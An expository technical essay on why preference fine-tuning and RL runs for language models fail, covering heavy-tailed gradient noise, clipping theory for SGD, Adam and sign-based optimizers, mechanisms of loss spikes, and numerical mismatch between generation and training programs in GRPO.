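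The harm from this bias depends on where the rare large gradients come from. Clipping may help if they come from mislabeled preference pairs, but if they come from an uncommon kind of prompt that the labelers judged correctly, it weakens what the model learns from those prompts in every run.

### Adam and AdaGrad without clipping

Language-model training rarely has a convex loss. For smooth losses of any shape, theorems usually bound the gradient norm, averaged over the steps of the run. Zhang and colleagues proved that for clipped SGD its expected value falls as

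$$K^{-\frac{p-1}{3p-2}}$$

They also showed that no method using only noisy gradients can improve on this rate in the worst case. Halving the bound takes 16 times as many steps at $p=2$, 32 times at $p=1.5$ and 256 times at $p=1.2$. According to Liu (2026), in *Can Adaptive Gradient Methods Converge under Heavy-Tailed Noise?*, later proofs showed that the same rate holds with high probability.

Chezhegov and colleagues prove that Adam still needs clipping, even though it divides each step by the size of recent gradients. They prove the same for AdaGrad, an older method that divides by the root of the sum of all past squared gradients. Their counterexample has one parameter and a convex loss, and only the first gradient contains noise. With a small probability, that gradient is enormous. The denominator then becomes very large and stays large, so the later steps are too short to reach the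 minimum. Without clipping, the number of steps needed to guarantee success with probability $1-\delta$ grows as a power of $1/\delta$ instead of its logarithm.

The noise in this counterexample has finite variance, so a guarantee can fail for single runs even without a power-law tail, as long as a sufficiently large draw is possible.

For Adam, the proof assumes $\beta_2=1-1/T$, where $T$ is the total number of steps, so gradients from the whole run still affect the denominator. In a long pretraining run with $\beta_2=0.999$, a gradient has little effect after a few thousand steps. But fine-tuning can be short enough to meet the proof's assumption. One pass over 128,000 preference pairs in batches of 128 takes 1,000 steps, for which $1-1/T$ is exactly 0.999. The counterexample is still a worst case, and Adam could do much better on a typical loss.

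Clipping removes the problem if it is applied before both of Adam's running averages, as is usual. Chezhegov and colleagues then prove a high-probability bound that matches Zhang's rate up to logarithmic factors. But most of their theorems cover a variant whose denominator leaves out the current gradient, which Liu points out developers rarely use. Their theorem for the usual version, where the denominator includes the current gradient, assumes that all parameters share one denominator and that the loss is bounded above. One must also know $p$ to set the learning rate and clipping threshold.

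Chezhegov and colleagues also fine-tuned ALBERT, a small relative of BERT, 100 times with each optimizer. On CoLA, a test of whether sentences are grammatical, the validation loss varied widely across runs with unclipped Adam and much less with clipping. On RTE, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, clipping made little difference. This fits the theory, because the gradient noise was heavier-tailed on CoLA. But the two datasets differ in many other ways, and the researchers tuned the clipping threshold while keeping Adam's batch size and learning rate. The experiment is good evidence that clipping can make fine-tuning runs more alike, but weaker evidence that this effect depends on how heavy-tailed the noise is.

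Chezhegov and colleagues note that unclipped methods can have good high-probability bounds if the noise is bounded. DPO noise at fixed parameters is bounded, but the bound may be too large to give a useful guarantee. Oowada and Iiduka (2026), in *On the Convergence of Vanilla Adam under Heavy-Tailed Noise and Index Sampling*, analyze Adam on a fixed dataset and find that the constants in their bound can grow with the dataset's size. Heavy tails in the distribution the data came from can therefore weaken the guarantee even though the variance is finite.

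### The 2026 results for unmodified optimizers

Several 2026 papers show that popular optimizers converge on average under heavy-tailed noise without clipping. Liu proved this for AdaGrad when $p$ is above 4/3. AdaGrad can be run without knowing $p$, which is used to set the threshold in clipped SGD. However, AdaGrad's proven rate is much slower than that of clipped SGD, and it vanishes as $p$ approaches 4/3. Liu also derived a lower bound showing that AdaGrad cannot generally match the best possible rate. The gap between this bound and the proven rate is wide, so AdaGrad may converge faster than has been proven.

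*The Convergence Behavior of Adam under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (Pang, 2026) proves a bound in expectation for the same range of $p$, but for a version of Adam in which all parameters share one denominator. This version also multiplies each step by a random number, which ordinary Adam does not do. The bound improves to the best known rate for its setting if the optimizer limits the length of each update.

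Oowada and Iiduka analyze the usual version, which has a separate denominator for each parameter. Their noise assumption ties $p$ to the smoothness of the loss. Under the standard smoothness condition, where the gradient changes at most in proportion to the distance moved, their theorem covers only $p=2$ and so doesn't apply to noise with infinite variance.

Sign-based optimizers fix the size of each update, so an extreme minibatch can change its direction but cannot lengthen it. *Sign-Based Optimizers Are Effective Under Heavy-Tailed Noise* gives SignSGD, Lion and Muon the same rate as clipped SGD. It also lets the noise grow with the gradient:

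$$\mathbb{E}|\xi_i|^p\le\sigma_{0,i}^p+\sigma_{1,i}^p\,|\nabla_iL|^p$$

Here $i$ labels a parameter, $\sigma_{0,i}$ is the part of the noise that is always present, and $\sigma_{1,i}$ sets how fast the rest grows with the slope. The theorem for SignSGD requires a batch size of at least $(64\sqrt2\,\sigma_1)^{p/(p-1)}$, where $\sigma_1$ is the largest of the $\sigma_{1,i}$. If $\sigma_1=1$, the minimum is 8,192 at $p=2$ and about 741,000 at $p=1.5$. An Olmo 3 batch has 128 pairs. The theorem does not cover batches smaller than the minimum, though they may work well in practice.

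*Tight Complexity of Muon under Heavy-Tailed Noise* shows that the number of noisy gradients needed to reach a given gradient norm also grows in proportion to the smaller dimension of the weight matrix. The norm here is the sum of the gradient's singular values. A matching lower bound shows that no gradient-based method can avoid this factor when the larger dimension is big enough.

The table compares the rates, ignoring logarithmic factors. The last column gives the increase in steps needed to halve the bound at $p=1.5$.

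| Method and source | Kind of bound | Quantity bounded | Rate | Steps to halve it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clipped SGD (Zhang and colleagues) | expected | gradient norm | $K^{-(p-1)/(3p-2)}$ | 32 times |
| Clipped Adam, shared denominator (Chezhegov and colleagues) | high-probability | gradient norm | $K^{-(p-1)/(3p-2)}$ | 32 times |
| SignSGD (*Sign-Based Optimizers Are Effective Under Heavy-Tailed Noise*) | expected | gradient norm | $K^{-(p-1)/(3p-2)}$ | 32 times |
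| AdaGrad (Liu) | expected | gradient norm | $K^{-(3p-4)/(4p)}$ | 4,096 times |
| Adam, shared denominator (Pang) | expected | smoothed gradient norm | $K^{-1/(5p/(3p-4)+3/2)}$ | about 93,000 times |
| Clipped SGD, convex loss (Nekrasova and colleagues) | high-probability | loss above its minimum | $K^{-(p-1)/p}$ | 8 times |

These are worst-case upper bounds, so a slow rate may reflect a weak proof technique rather than a slow optimizer. All the bounds in the rows without clipping hold in expectation, so a developer who wants a guarantee about a single run would still have to apply Markov's inequality.

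### How training can create heavy tails

The theorems so far take heavy-tailed noise as given. Training can also produce a power law from bounded data, through repeated multiplication. Consider a parameter $x$ that changes at each step by

$$x'=Mx+b$$

where $b$ is a positive constant, and $M$ is 2 with probability $q$ and 1/2 otherwise. If $q$ is below one half, halvings outnumber doublings, and $x$ settles into a stable distribution. It can still become very large after an unlucky series of doublings. Ten in a row multiply it by more than 1,000.

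The tail index $\alpha$ is the positive solution of $\mathbb{E}[M^\alpha]=1$:

$$q\,2^\alpha+(1-q)\,2^{-\alpha}=1\quad\Longrightarrow\quad 2^\alpha=\frac{1-q}{q}$$

With $q=1/5$, the right-hand side is 4 and the index is 2, so the variance is infinite. With $q=1/3$, the right-hand side is 2 and the index is 1, so even the mean does not exist. Both results hold even though the random inputs to the recursion never exceed 2.

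The heavy tail takes time to build up. When $b=1$ and $q=1/5$, the average of $x$ settles at 5, but the average of $x^2$ keeps rising by about 9 per step because nothing shrinks it when $\mathbb{E}[M^2]=1$. After any finite number of steps, $x$ is bounded above and all its moments are finite.

Because $M$ only doubles or halves, the tail is not a pure power law. *Implicit renewal theory in the arithmetic case* (Kevei, 2016) shows that in such cases the power law keeps its exponent but is multiplied by a factor that repeats at regular intervals on a logarithmic scale, here with every doubling of $x$.

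SGD on a simple regression has the same form. Take the loss $\tfrac12(ax-y)^2$ on an example with input $a$ and target $y$. One step with learning rate $\eta$ gives

$$x'=(1-\eta a^2)\,x+\eta ay$$

The curvature of this example's loss is $a^2$, so a step with learning rate $\eta$ multiplies $x$ by $1-\eta a^2$. If $\eta a^2=1/2$, the step halves $x$. If $\eta a^2=3$, the multiplier is −2, which doubles the size of $x$ and flips its sign. Any example with $\eta a^2$ above 2 moves $x$ farther from zero. This happens more often when the learning rate or curvature is higher, and less often with a larger batch, because the step averages over examples.

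Gürbüzbalaban, Şimşekli and Zhu (2020), in *The Heavy-Tail Phenomenon in SGD*, worked this out for linear regression with $d$ parameters and Gaussian inputs of variance $s^2$. The parameters have infinite variance in the long run when the learning rate reaches

$$\eta_{\text{crit}}=\frac{2B}{s^2(d+B+1)}$$

where $B$ is the batch size. With 100 parameters and $s=1$, the critical rate is about 0.02 for single examples and 0.18 for batches of ten. At still higher rates, training may fail to settle at all.

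In *Multiplicative noise and heavy tails in stochastic optimization*, Hodgkinson and Mahoney (2020) extend the idea to nonlinear models and other optimizers. They assume the update brings nearby parameter settings closer together on average but pushes distant ones apart with positive probability. They also note that data with finitely many values can produce the power law. Gürbüzbalaban and colleagues point out that general conditions of this kind are very hard to check for a real network.

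This mechanism complicates any test of whether gradient noise is heavy-tailed. In the regression example, the gradient grows with $x$, so gradients logged during training can develop a power-law tail even if the noise at any fixed parameter value is bounded. Freezing the model and resampling minibatches would not reveal that tail.

Ordinary fine-tuning probably doesn't work this way. The linear theory assumes fresh data at every step, a constant learning rate and enough steps to reach a stable distribution, whereas fine-tuning is short and often lowers the learning rate over time. If the inputs are bounded and the learning rate is low enough, no multiplier exceeds 1 and the power law disappears. Clipping also stops the multiplication in plain SGD, because it limits every step to length $\eta c$, however far the parameters have moved. When Gürbüzbalaban and colleagues replaced SGD with RMSProp,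 which divides by recent gradient sizes as Adam does, most of their estimated tail indices were close to 2, the value for a Gaussian.

In experiments on small neural networks trained with SGD, tails were heavier at higher ratios of learning rate to batch size. But each estimate pooled all the parameters in a layer, so unequal variances may have lowered the estimates.

### Gradient norm, training loss and behavior

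Even the best of these bounds limits only the gradient norm or the training loss. Liu explains that theorists use the gradient norm for non-convex losses because finding the lowest point can be computationally intractable. Proofs instead aim for a point where the loss is nearly flat, but there may be many such points, and some may have a high loss. The table's bounds for non-convex losses also apply to an average over the steps of a run or to a randomly chosen point, not specifically to the final model that a developer would release.

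A low training loss doesn't determine how the model behaves. The DPO loss depends only on the policy's log-ratios for responses in the dataset. Suppose the policy gives the preferred response a probability of 0.02 and the rejected one 0.01. If both probabilities fall to a tenth of their values, the difference between the log-ratios stays the same, and so does the loss on that pair. The lost probability goes to other responses, and the loss on that pair doesn't determine whether those are helpful or harmful. Two policies can also match on every training pair but respond differently to a prompt outside the dataset.

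Runs can reach different solutions even when every one of them satisfies a high-probability bound. The loss $(x^2-1)^2$ has two minima, at −1 and +1, where both the loss and the gradient are zero. If training starts at 0 with small symmetric noise, about half the runs will end near each minimum. Even if an optimizer finds a minimum almost every time, which one it finds can remain just as unpredictable, and this can happen with Gaussian noise.

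## Loss spikes: an extreme batch or an unstable step

The second claim in the heavy-tail explanation is that extreme gradients cause loss spikes. In this account, training goes well until an unusual minibatch produces a huge gradient, and the resulting step moves the parameters to where the loss is much higher. In a rival account, the loss has become so sharply curved that an ordinary step overshoots the minimum, the next one overshoots by more, and the loss climbs. This would happen even if every step used the full-data gradient.

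Gradient norms jump whether an extreme batch or an unstable step causes the loss spike. *SPAM* (2025), which proposes a modified version of Adam, reports that sudden large gradients coincided with bumps in the loss early in language-model pretraining, as we would expect under either explanation.

### The curvature threshold

Take a loss with one parameter, $L(\theta)=\tfrac12\lambda\theta^2$. Its curvature is $\lambda$ and its gradient is $\lambda\theta$, so one step of gradient descent gives

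$$\theta'=\theta-\eta\lambda\theta=(1-\eta\lambda)\,\theta$$

The parameter gets closer to the minimum at 0 only if $|1-\eta\lambda|<1$, which means $\lambda<2/\eta$. With a learning rate of 0.1, the curvature must be below 20. At a curvature of 19, each step multiplies $\theta$ by −0.9, so the parameter crosses the minimum and ends up 10% closer to it. At 21, the multiplier is −1.1, so even without gradient noise, after 50 steps the parameter is 117 times as far from the minimum and the loss is almost 14,000 times as high.

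In a network with many parameters, the curvature of the loss depends on the direction. The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, gives the curvature in every direction, and its largest eigenvalue $\lambda_{\max}$ is the curvature in the sharpest one. During full-batch gradient descent, $\lambda_{\max}$ often rises to about $2/\eta$ and then stays near that value, while the loss keeps falling when measured over many steps. Researchers call this regime the edge of stability.

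Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, tested how close training was to becoming unstable at more than 3,000 checkpoints from language models with up to 787 million parameters. At each checkpoint, they simulated training at several learning rates on a quadratic approximation of the loss, corrected for negative curvature. At many checkpoints, the simulation diverged at a learning rate only slightly above the one used in the real run. The real runs stayed stable, so training close to the stability threshold is normal and doesn't by itself produce a spike.

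Minibatches differ in curvature as well as in gradient, so an unlucky series of them can make training unstable even when none is extreme. Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *A Defense of the Quadratic Model*, give an example with a learning rate of 1 and two equally likely minibatches, whose curvatures are 1 and 3. A step on the first multiplies $\theta$ by 0, and a step on the second multiplies it by −2. After ten steps, $\theta$ is zero in 1,023 runs out of 1,024. In the remaining run, which drew the second minibatch every time, it is 1,024 times its starting size. In their experiments with a 150-million-parameter language model, training with small and medium batches was close to this noise-driven instability, while with batches of 1,024 sequences the learning rate alone set the stability limit.

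### One extreme gradient under SGD and Adam

An extreme batch explains loss spikes well under plain SGD, because a gradient 10,000 times larger than usual makes the step 10,000 times larger too. With Adam, the same gradient enlarges the step far less.

Suppose a coordinate has had gradients of size 1, in some tiny unit, for so long that $m$ and $v$ have both settled at 1. Each step then moves the parameter by one learning rate. Now a gradient of 10,000 arrives. With $\beta_1=0.9$, $\beta_2=0.999$ and no bias correction,

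$$m=0.9+0.1\times10^4\approx1{,}001,\qquad v=0.999+0.001\times10^8\approx100{,}001,\qquad \frac{m}{\sqrt v}\approx3.2$$

The parameter moves by only 3.2 learning rates. A gradient a million times larger than usual would move it the same distance, because the ratio approaches $(1-\beta_1)/\sqrt{1-\beta_2}\approx3.16$. Momentum carries it further over the next few dozen steps, to a total of about 32 learning rates.

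The outlier affects $v$ for longer, as in the counterexample for unclipped Adam. Right after the outlier, $\sqrt v$ is 316 times its old value, and the outlier's contribution to $v$ takes about 11,500 steps to shrink to the size of an ordinary one. In a DPO run with 1,000 steps left, this coordinate's steps would still be about 1/190 of their normal size at the end. *SPAM* addresses this lasting effect by resetting the momentum as well as clipping.

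Adam's limit of 3.2 holds because Adam updates $v$ before dividing by it. Meterez and colleagues accidentally showed what happens without that update when they froze $v$ to simplify their simulations. When a rare token is missing from many batches, the gradient of its embedding (the vector that represents it) is zero and $v$ decays almost to zero. Once the token reappeared, the frozen optimizer divided a normal gradient by a tiny number. Training diverged after a single outsized step under nearly every combination of settings, until they removed the most extreme 1% of sequences.

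Clipping by the global norm helps in some cases and hardly at all in others. Take a million parameters whose ordinary gradients are 0.0005 each, for a total norm of 0.5, and clip at 1:

| Gradients that grow 10,000-fold | Norm before clipping | Adam step without clipping | Adam step with clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| all of them | 5,000 | 3.2 learning rates | 1.1 learning rates |
| only one | 5.02 | 3.2 learning rates | 3.2 learning rates |

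When every coordinate of the gradient grows, clipping reduces them all to twice their usual size. When only one grows, clipping scales the whole gradient to a fifth of its size. The outlier is still about 2,000 times its usual size, so Adam moves that coordinate as far as it would without clipping, while all the others lose four fifths of their gradient for that step. The outlier supplies 99% of the squared norm both before and after clipping.

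Clipping limits the length of the gradient, but the outlier still determines its direction. The clipping theorems allow for a wrong direction on rare steps because later steps can correct it, but in the TinyLoRA runs the damage lasted. With Adam, one parameter moving by 3.2 times the learning rate is unlikely to matter. To cause a visible spike, an outlier has to move many parameters at once or occur when the model is already close to instability.

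### How Adam can cause a spike without noise

Adam can bring a model close to instability by itself. It divides the gradient by $\sqrt v$, which has the same effect as dividing the curvature by $\sqrt v$. Momentum raises the threshold by a factor of $(1+\beta_1)/(1-\beta_1)$, so for one parameter and $\beta_1=0.9$ the condition for stability becomes

$$\frac{\lambda}{\sqrt v}<\frac{38}{\eta}$$

As training succeeds, gradients shrink and $v$ shrinks with them, so the left-hand side grows even if the curvature stays the same. Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam*, demonstrated this on the loss $\tfrac12\theta^2$, which has a constant curvature of 1 and uses no data. At each learning rate, the loss fell steadily and then shot up when $\eta/\sqrt v$ reached about 38.

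The spike is large when $v$ responds slowly to the gradient. In one run with $\beta_2=0.99$, the curvature passed the threshold at step 782 and the gradient began to grow, but it was still tiny compared with the old gradients stored in $v$. As a result, $v$ kept falling until step 845, and the step size kept rising when it should have been falling. By then the gradient had grown enough to raise $v$ and end the spike. With $\beta_1=0.6$ and $\beta_2=0.5$, $v$ followed the gradient closely and the loss only oscillated.

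In a real network, passing the threshold in the sharpest direction doesn't have to raise the loss, since the step may go mostly in other directions. For gradient descent with gradient $g$ and Hessian $H$, one step changes the loss by approximately

$$-\eta\|g\|^2+\tfrac12\eta^2\,g^\top Hg$$

which is positive when

$$\lambda_{\text{grad}}=\frac{g^\top Hg}{\|g\|^2}>\frac{2}{\eta}$$

$\lambda_{\text{grad}}$ is the curvature along the gradient. Suppose the learning rate is 0.1 and the curvature is 30 in one direction and 1 in another. The larger curvature exceeds the threshold of 20. But if only 10% of the squared gradient norm lies in that direction, then $\lambda_{\text{grad}}=0.1\times30+0.9\times1=3.9$, and the loss still falls. The loss rises only when that share exceeds about 66%. For Adam, Bai and colleagues use the same formula with a Hessian rescaled for $v$ and momentum.

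One test of the criterion used a two-layer network that learned a sum of two sine waves from 200 points. With Adam, the loss spiked 7 times, and the largest rescaled curvature exceeded $2/\eta$ at 10 steps. Spikes occurred only when the curvature along the gradient was also above the threshold.

The evidence from language models is weaker. Most of the curvature measurements used full-batch gradients. Bai and colleagues trained a 10-million-parameter Transformer on a synthetic reasoning task in batches of 2,048. Minibatch noise made the criterion unreliable, so they used its lowest value over three consecutive steps. This version matched all seven spikes in that run, but it can't forecast spikes because one of the three values comes from the step after the one being assessed. They also trained a 187-million-parameter model on 100 billion tokens and found that the criterion passed the threshold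 during the one spike they examined closely.

Lowering $\beta_2$ reduced the spikes in both language models. Bai and colleagues count this in favor of their mechanism, but it would also help against extreme batches. Cutting $\beta_2$ from 0.999 to 0.9 lowers the largest move a single outlier can cause from 3.2 learning rates to 0.32. The result therefore confirms that $v$ matters but doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

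### Spikes that depend on the data

*2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports direct signs that data can set off a spike. Batches at which spikes occurred often contained long runs of repeated words or phrases. The OLMo 2 developers removed documents with 32 or more repeats of the same short sequence and excluded any remaining runs of this kind from the loss. Spikes became less frequent but did not stop. The same repeated text could cause a spike in a larger model but not in a smaller one, or in one data order but not after reshuffling. Such text also appeared in batches that caused no spike.

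Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes*, got a similar result when they used very high learning rates to provoke spikes in small models. Ignoring the 0.2% of tokens with the highest losses removed the major spikes, though the model then learned less well. Skipping whole batches with unusually high losses and restoring the optimizer's earlier state only postponed the next spike. At the peak of one spike, a single token had a loss of 610 nats, and replacing the token before it with a comma cut that loss to 12.7. So a few tokens can account for most of a spike's height without causing the model's fragility.

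*K2-Horizon* (2026), the report on a family of open language models, describes the largest natural replay experiment. Near step 199,555 of the first pretraining phase of the 375-billion-parameter model, the loss jumped from about 0.9 to 18. The developers resumed from a checkpoint at step 199,500, and of the six attempts that reached step 199,538, five spiked within the next few steps. When they resumed from step 196,000 instead, the run passed the same point without a spike. More spikes soon followed, including one near step 200,520 that persisted through more than forty resumes until the developers again went back to an earlier checkpoint.

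If the replays used the same data order, as is usual, the batches near step 199,538 were not enough to cause the spike on their own, because they did no harm to a slightly different model. They may still have been necessary, since all the failed attempts used the same data. Chen and colleagues note that PaLM's developers similarly could not reproduce spikes in that 540-billion-parameter Google model by replaying the same batches from other checkpoints.

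Most large gradients seem to have no consequences when training uses clipping. Across 32 small language models in *Does the Mixer Matter?* (2026), 4,089 of 11.6 million updates had a gradient norm more than five times the recent median. The largest norm was 385, yet all 32 runs finished. In *OPEN-1B* (2026), clipping took effect on only 0.16% of steps after the early phase, never on two steps in a row, and training recovered immediately each time. The developers suspect odd batches, such as those with little variety in their tokens. Extreme batches probably did cause the large gradients here, but no lasting disturbance followed. All these runs used clipping, so they can't show what the same gradients would have done without it.

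Chen and colleagues also found a type of spike that neither account covers. AdamW can make all of a model's output logits drift upward together. In exact arithmetic, this drift would not affect the probabilities, which depend only on the differences between logits. But near 600, neighboring bfloat16 numbers are 4 apart, so logits of 600 and 601.9 would both round to 600, even though the second token should be almost seven times as probable as the first. In models with 28 million parameters, runs with a bfloat16 output layer eventually diverged and did not recover, while runs with a 32-bit output layer stayed stable for all five seeds.

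### Clipping relative to recent gradients

A fixed clipping threshold works badly for some runs. If gradient norms are usually around 0.05, a threshold of 1 lets through a gradient ten times the usual size. If they are usually around 20, it clips nearly every gradient to length 1. *ZClip* (2025) instead sets the threshold using gradient norms from recent steps.

Some methods also give different parts of the model their own limits, so that an outlier in one part doesn't shrink updates to the rest. *AGGC* (2026) does this for groups of parameters, with both lower and upper limits. *Reactive Optimizers* (2026) describes an AI agent that could change the optimizer while an image-generating model trained. The agent traced 17 of 18 gradient spikes to one component and gave each weight tensor a threshold based on its own history.

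Gradients still spike much more often with some of these methods than with others. *CAST* (2026) compares several of them over 4,500 pretraining steps, counting steps whose gradient norm before clipping was more than twice the recent median. ZClip had 75 such steps, including one with a norm of 919, while AdaGC, another adaptive method, had six. The counts therefore reflect how each method affected the course of training, but they don't show how much harm a spike did.

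Even if clipping prevents spikes, extreme batches may not have caused them, because clipping can also contain an instability that involves no noise. In the earlier example of a quadratic with curvature 21 and a learning rate of 0.1, the parameter moves ever farther from the minimum. Clipping the gradient at 1 limits each step to 0.1, so the parameter ends up bouncing between roughly +0.05 and −0.05 instead.

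Clipping is also a poor defense against data that are consistently wrong. In another experiment, *Reactive Optimizers* inserted stretches of random images and labels into the training of an image classifier. The agent-run optimizer lost 50 and 66 percentage points of test accuracy in the first two stretches, about as much as ordinary optimizers did. The agent then tried clipping and later added a rule that held back batches with unusually high losses.

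### Four tests

An experimenter who has a checkpoint from just before a spike, including the optimizer's running averages, can test the two accounts directly.

| Test | If an extreme batch is to blame | If the step is unstable |
|---|---|---|
| Replay the step with another batch | the spike disappears and does not soon return | the spike returns within a few steps |
| Use a much larger batch | the spike shrinks or disappears | the spike remains, even with the full dataset |
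| Lower the learning rate by 10% | the parameters jump about 10% less far | the growth may stop completely |
| Inspect per-example gradients before the loss rises | a few examples dominate | many gradients grow together in one direction |

The replay should test the suspect batch on an earlier checkpoint and other batches on the vulnerable checkpoint. If neither test causes a spike, the spike needs both the suspect batch and the vulnerable checkpoint. The OLMo 2 findings point to such combinations. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), the report on a 300-billion-parameter model, describes a recipe that already includes part of this test. When the software detects a spike, it skips the update and puts the same data back into later batches.

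The larger-batch test requires a fixed learning rate, although developers often raise it along with the batch size. *COPUS* (2026) attributes spikes at such changes to Adam, whose $v$ needs a few steps to adjust to the new gradients. A larger batch also reduces the noise that contributes to $v$, which can lengthen Adam's steps and create a new instability. To avoid this, an experimenter could keep using the values of $v$ from the original run for a few steps. If the spike then disappears, the cause could still be either an extreme batch or the noise-driven instability described by Meterez and colleagues, and the experimenter would need the per-example gradients to tell which.

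A longer experiment could test whether spikes still occur without minibatch noise, using the design Kunstner and colleagues used to study Adam's advantage over SGD. They raised the batch size roughly fourfold at a time until it covered the full dataset, and retuned the learning rate for each batch size.

A small cut in the learning rate distinguishes an unstable step from an extreme batch better than a large cut does. In the quadratic with curvature 21, going from 0.1 to 0.09 changes the multiplier from −1.1 to −0.89, which turns growth into decay. The same cut would shrink the update from an extreme batch by only a tenth. A hundredfold cut would suppress both. *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025) reports that a much lower learning rate prevented loss spikes in the chemistry model MIST, and that smaller batches made them occur earlier. The team could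 not trace the spikes to any particular training example. These results fit noise-driven instability better than a few bad examples, though the large cut in the learning rate adds little evidence.

Raw gradient norms can be misleading with Adam, because a rare token's ordinary gradient may become very large after division by its tiny $\sqrt v$. The experimenter should therefore compare examples after this division and measure the curvature along the gradient at the same time.

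### From pretraining to fine-tuning

Nearly all of this evidence comes from pretraining, and some of it probably doesn't carry over to fine-tuning. Developers usually fine-tune at a much lower learning rate, which raises the curvature threshold. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) suggests that the pretraining learning rate $\eta$ holds the model's curvature near $2/\eta$. If fine-tuning then used a rate 100 times lower, the model would start at about a hundredth of the new curvature threshold. This estimate is rough because preference fine-tuning uses a different loss and resets Adam's averages. Cai and colleagues did find that language models left the edge of stability after a large enough cut in the learning rate, and sometimes stayed away from it for the rest of the run.

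K2-Horizon's later training provides similar evidence. During 24,500 steps at a tenth of the peak learning rate, the flagship model had ten spike episodes, all barely above the detection limit. But the developers had also changed the data and lengthened the context, so the lower rate may account for only part of the improvement.

In a short run, Adam's second-moment estimate $v$ has less time to shrink and make the steps unstable. Suppose gradients are steady for the first 100 steps of a DPO run and almost vanish for the next 900. With $\beta_2=0.999$ and the usual bias correction, $\sqrt v$ falls to about a quarter of its earlier value, so the steps become about four times as long relative to the gradient. After 10,000 steps of vanishing gradients in a long pretraining run, the factor could be about 150. At fine-tuning learning rates, a fourfold increase would often be too small to cross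 the stability threshold.

Smaller batches leave fine-tuning more exposed to extreme examples, but researchers disagree about how small batches affect stability. Cai and colleagues found no edge of stability at small batch sizes. Meterez and colleagues object that Cai's simulations ran for at most 50 steps, too few to process enough data to reveal instability caused by noise.

Replaying a batch is easy in a DPO run because the dataset is fixed. With PPO or GRPO, the experimenter must also have saved the sampled responses, their rewards and the token probabilities recorded during sampling. Otherwise the policy generates new responses during the replay, and the spike may disappear only because the batch has changed.

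## How RLHF, GRPO and DPO runs fail in practice

The TinyLoRA collapses are the clearest case of rare, extreme gradients destroying a run. Other documented failures are harder to attribute to such gradients, because in some the gradient spiked only after the reward had begun to fall, and in others no comparable spike appeared. The best-controlled experiment points to small numerical errors that push many updates in a wrong direction.

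Most of the recent evidence comes from reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. RLHF often runs on the same software, so it can suffer from the same numerical errors. It can also fail in ways that don't require extreme gradients. When OpenAI trained InstructGPT in 2022, for example, PPO lowered the model's scores on some public language tests, and OpenAI reduced the drop by mixing pretraining text into the updates.

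### How generation and training come to disagree

A reinforcement-learning step usually uses two programs. A generation program such as vLLM samples the responses and can record the probability of each token. The training program then recomputes these probabilities from the finished responses, because it needs them for the gradient. The two calculations round differently because the programs use different code and add numbers in different orders.

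*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) gives an example from an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. After the words "The problem states", the most probable next token in the generation program was "that". In the training program, with the same weights, it was a colon followed by a line break. The paper measures the mismatch on a token as

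$$\delta_t=\log\pi_{\text{train}}(y_t)-\log\pi_{\text{gen}}(y_t)$$

In tests with a 1.7-billion-parameter model, the average size of $\delta_t$ in a batch was small, but the largest was near 1. At that size, one program gives the token about 2.7 times the probability the other gives it.

Because of the mismatch, the training program computes the gradient for one policy using responses from a slightly different one. PPO and GRPO divide each token's current probability by an old probability, which developers can get in two ways. With recomputation, the training program calculates the old probability again before the first update, so the ratio starts at exactly 1, as if there were no mismatch. With bypass, developers use the probability that the generation program recorded, so the ratio reflects both the mismatch and any change in the policy.

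### The VeXact experiment

The researchers built VeXact to isolate the effect of the mismatch. It is a generation program that shares its model code with the training program and adds numbers in the same order regardless of the batch. Its token probabilities match the training program's bit for bit. The researchers could then train the same model with either vLLM or VeXact and change nothing else.

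They first used REINFORCE, a simple algorithm with one update per batch and no importance ratio or PPO clip. The larger model was Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that sends each token through only a few of its many subnetworks. With vLLM, the training reward reached 0.574 and then fell to 0.255 after step 280. The score on a mathematics competition fell from 0.293 to 0.067. With VeXact, the training reward reached 0.753 and the competition score reached 0.534.

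The mismatch therefore caused the failure, although the comparison used only one seed. The vLLM run also had abnormal losses and gradient norms as its reward fell. The mismatch might have damaged the model by producing extreme gradients, or the extreme gradients might have been a separate effect of the mismatch.

The GRPO runs help to separate these possibilities. They used the 1.7-billion-parameter model, with four updates per batch:

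| Source of old probabilities | Training reward | Loss and gradients |
|---|---|---|
| VeXact | stayed around 0.93 | stable |
| vLLM, recomputation | fell from 0.87 to 0.40 by step 650, partly recovered, then dropped to near zero around step 1,665 | gradient norm spiked after the first decline had begun |
| vLLM, bypass | fell to about 0.4 | no comparably large loss spikes |

VeXact also stayed more stable with two other seeds, a second dataset and a Llama model.

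The gradient spike in the recomputation run came too late to have started the decline, though it could have contributed to the final collapse. In the bypass run, the reward fell by more than half without a matching disturbance in the loss. These results are evidence that runs can fail without extreme minibatch gradients. They are weaker evidence about individual tokens, because one badly mismatched token may have little effect on the gradient norm of a whole batch.

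### A bias in the updates

During the first 700 steps of the recomputation run, the estimated KL divergence between the current and old policies looked normal, even as the reward fell. The experimenters found a problem when they separated tokens with positive and negative advantages and measured

$$C_t=-(\rho_t-1)A_t$$

For tokens that PPO does not clip, this loss has the same gradient as the usual one, but it is zero when the ratio is 1. With VeXact, using recorded or recomputed old probabilities gave the same values. With vLLM, the average stayed near zero with the recorded probabilities but shifted with the recomputed ones. The shift depended on the sign of the advantage and was larger for negative advantages, so the errors did not cancel across the batch.

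Bypass removes that distortion, but the gradient is still computed for the training program's version of the policy. An update can exploit a rounding error there without improving the responses that the generation program produces. One check compared token probabilities before and after early updates on grade-school math problems. With vLLM, 17.3% of token probabilities moved in the opposite direction to the sign of their advantage, compared with none with VeXact. The zero is surprising because tokens share parameters, so an update for one can easily disturb another. It would be worth repeating the check later in training.

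Unlike heavy-tailed noise, a bias like this accumulates in one direction. Suppose each step adds a bias of 0.1 and random noise of typical size 1. After $K$ steps, the bias adds up to $0.1K$. Independent noise with finite variance adds up to about $\sqrt K$, so the bias overtakes it after about 100 steps. If the noise instead has a tail index of 1.5, its sum grows as $K^{2/3}$, and the bias overtakes it after about 1,000 steps.

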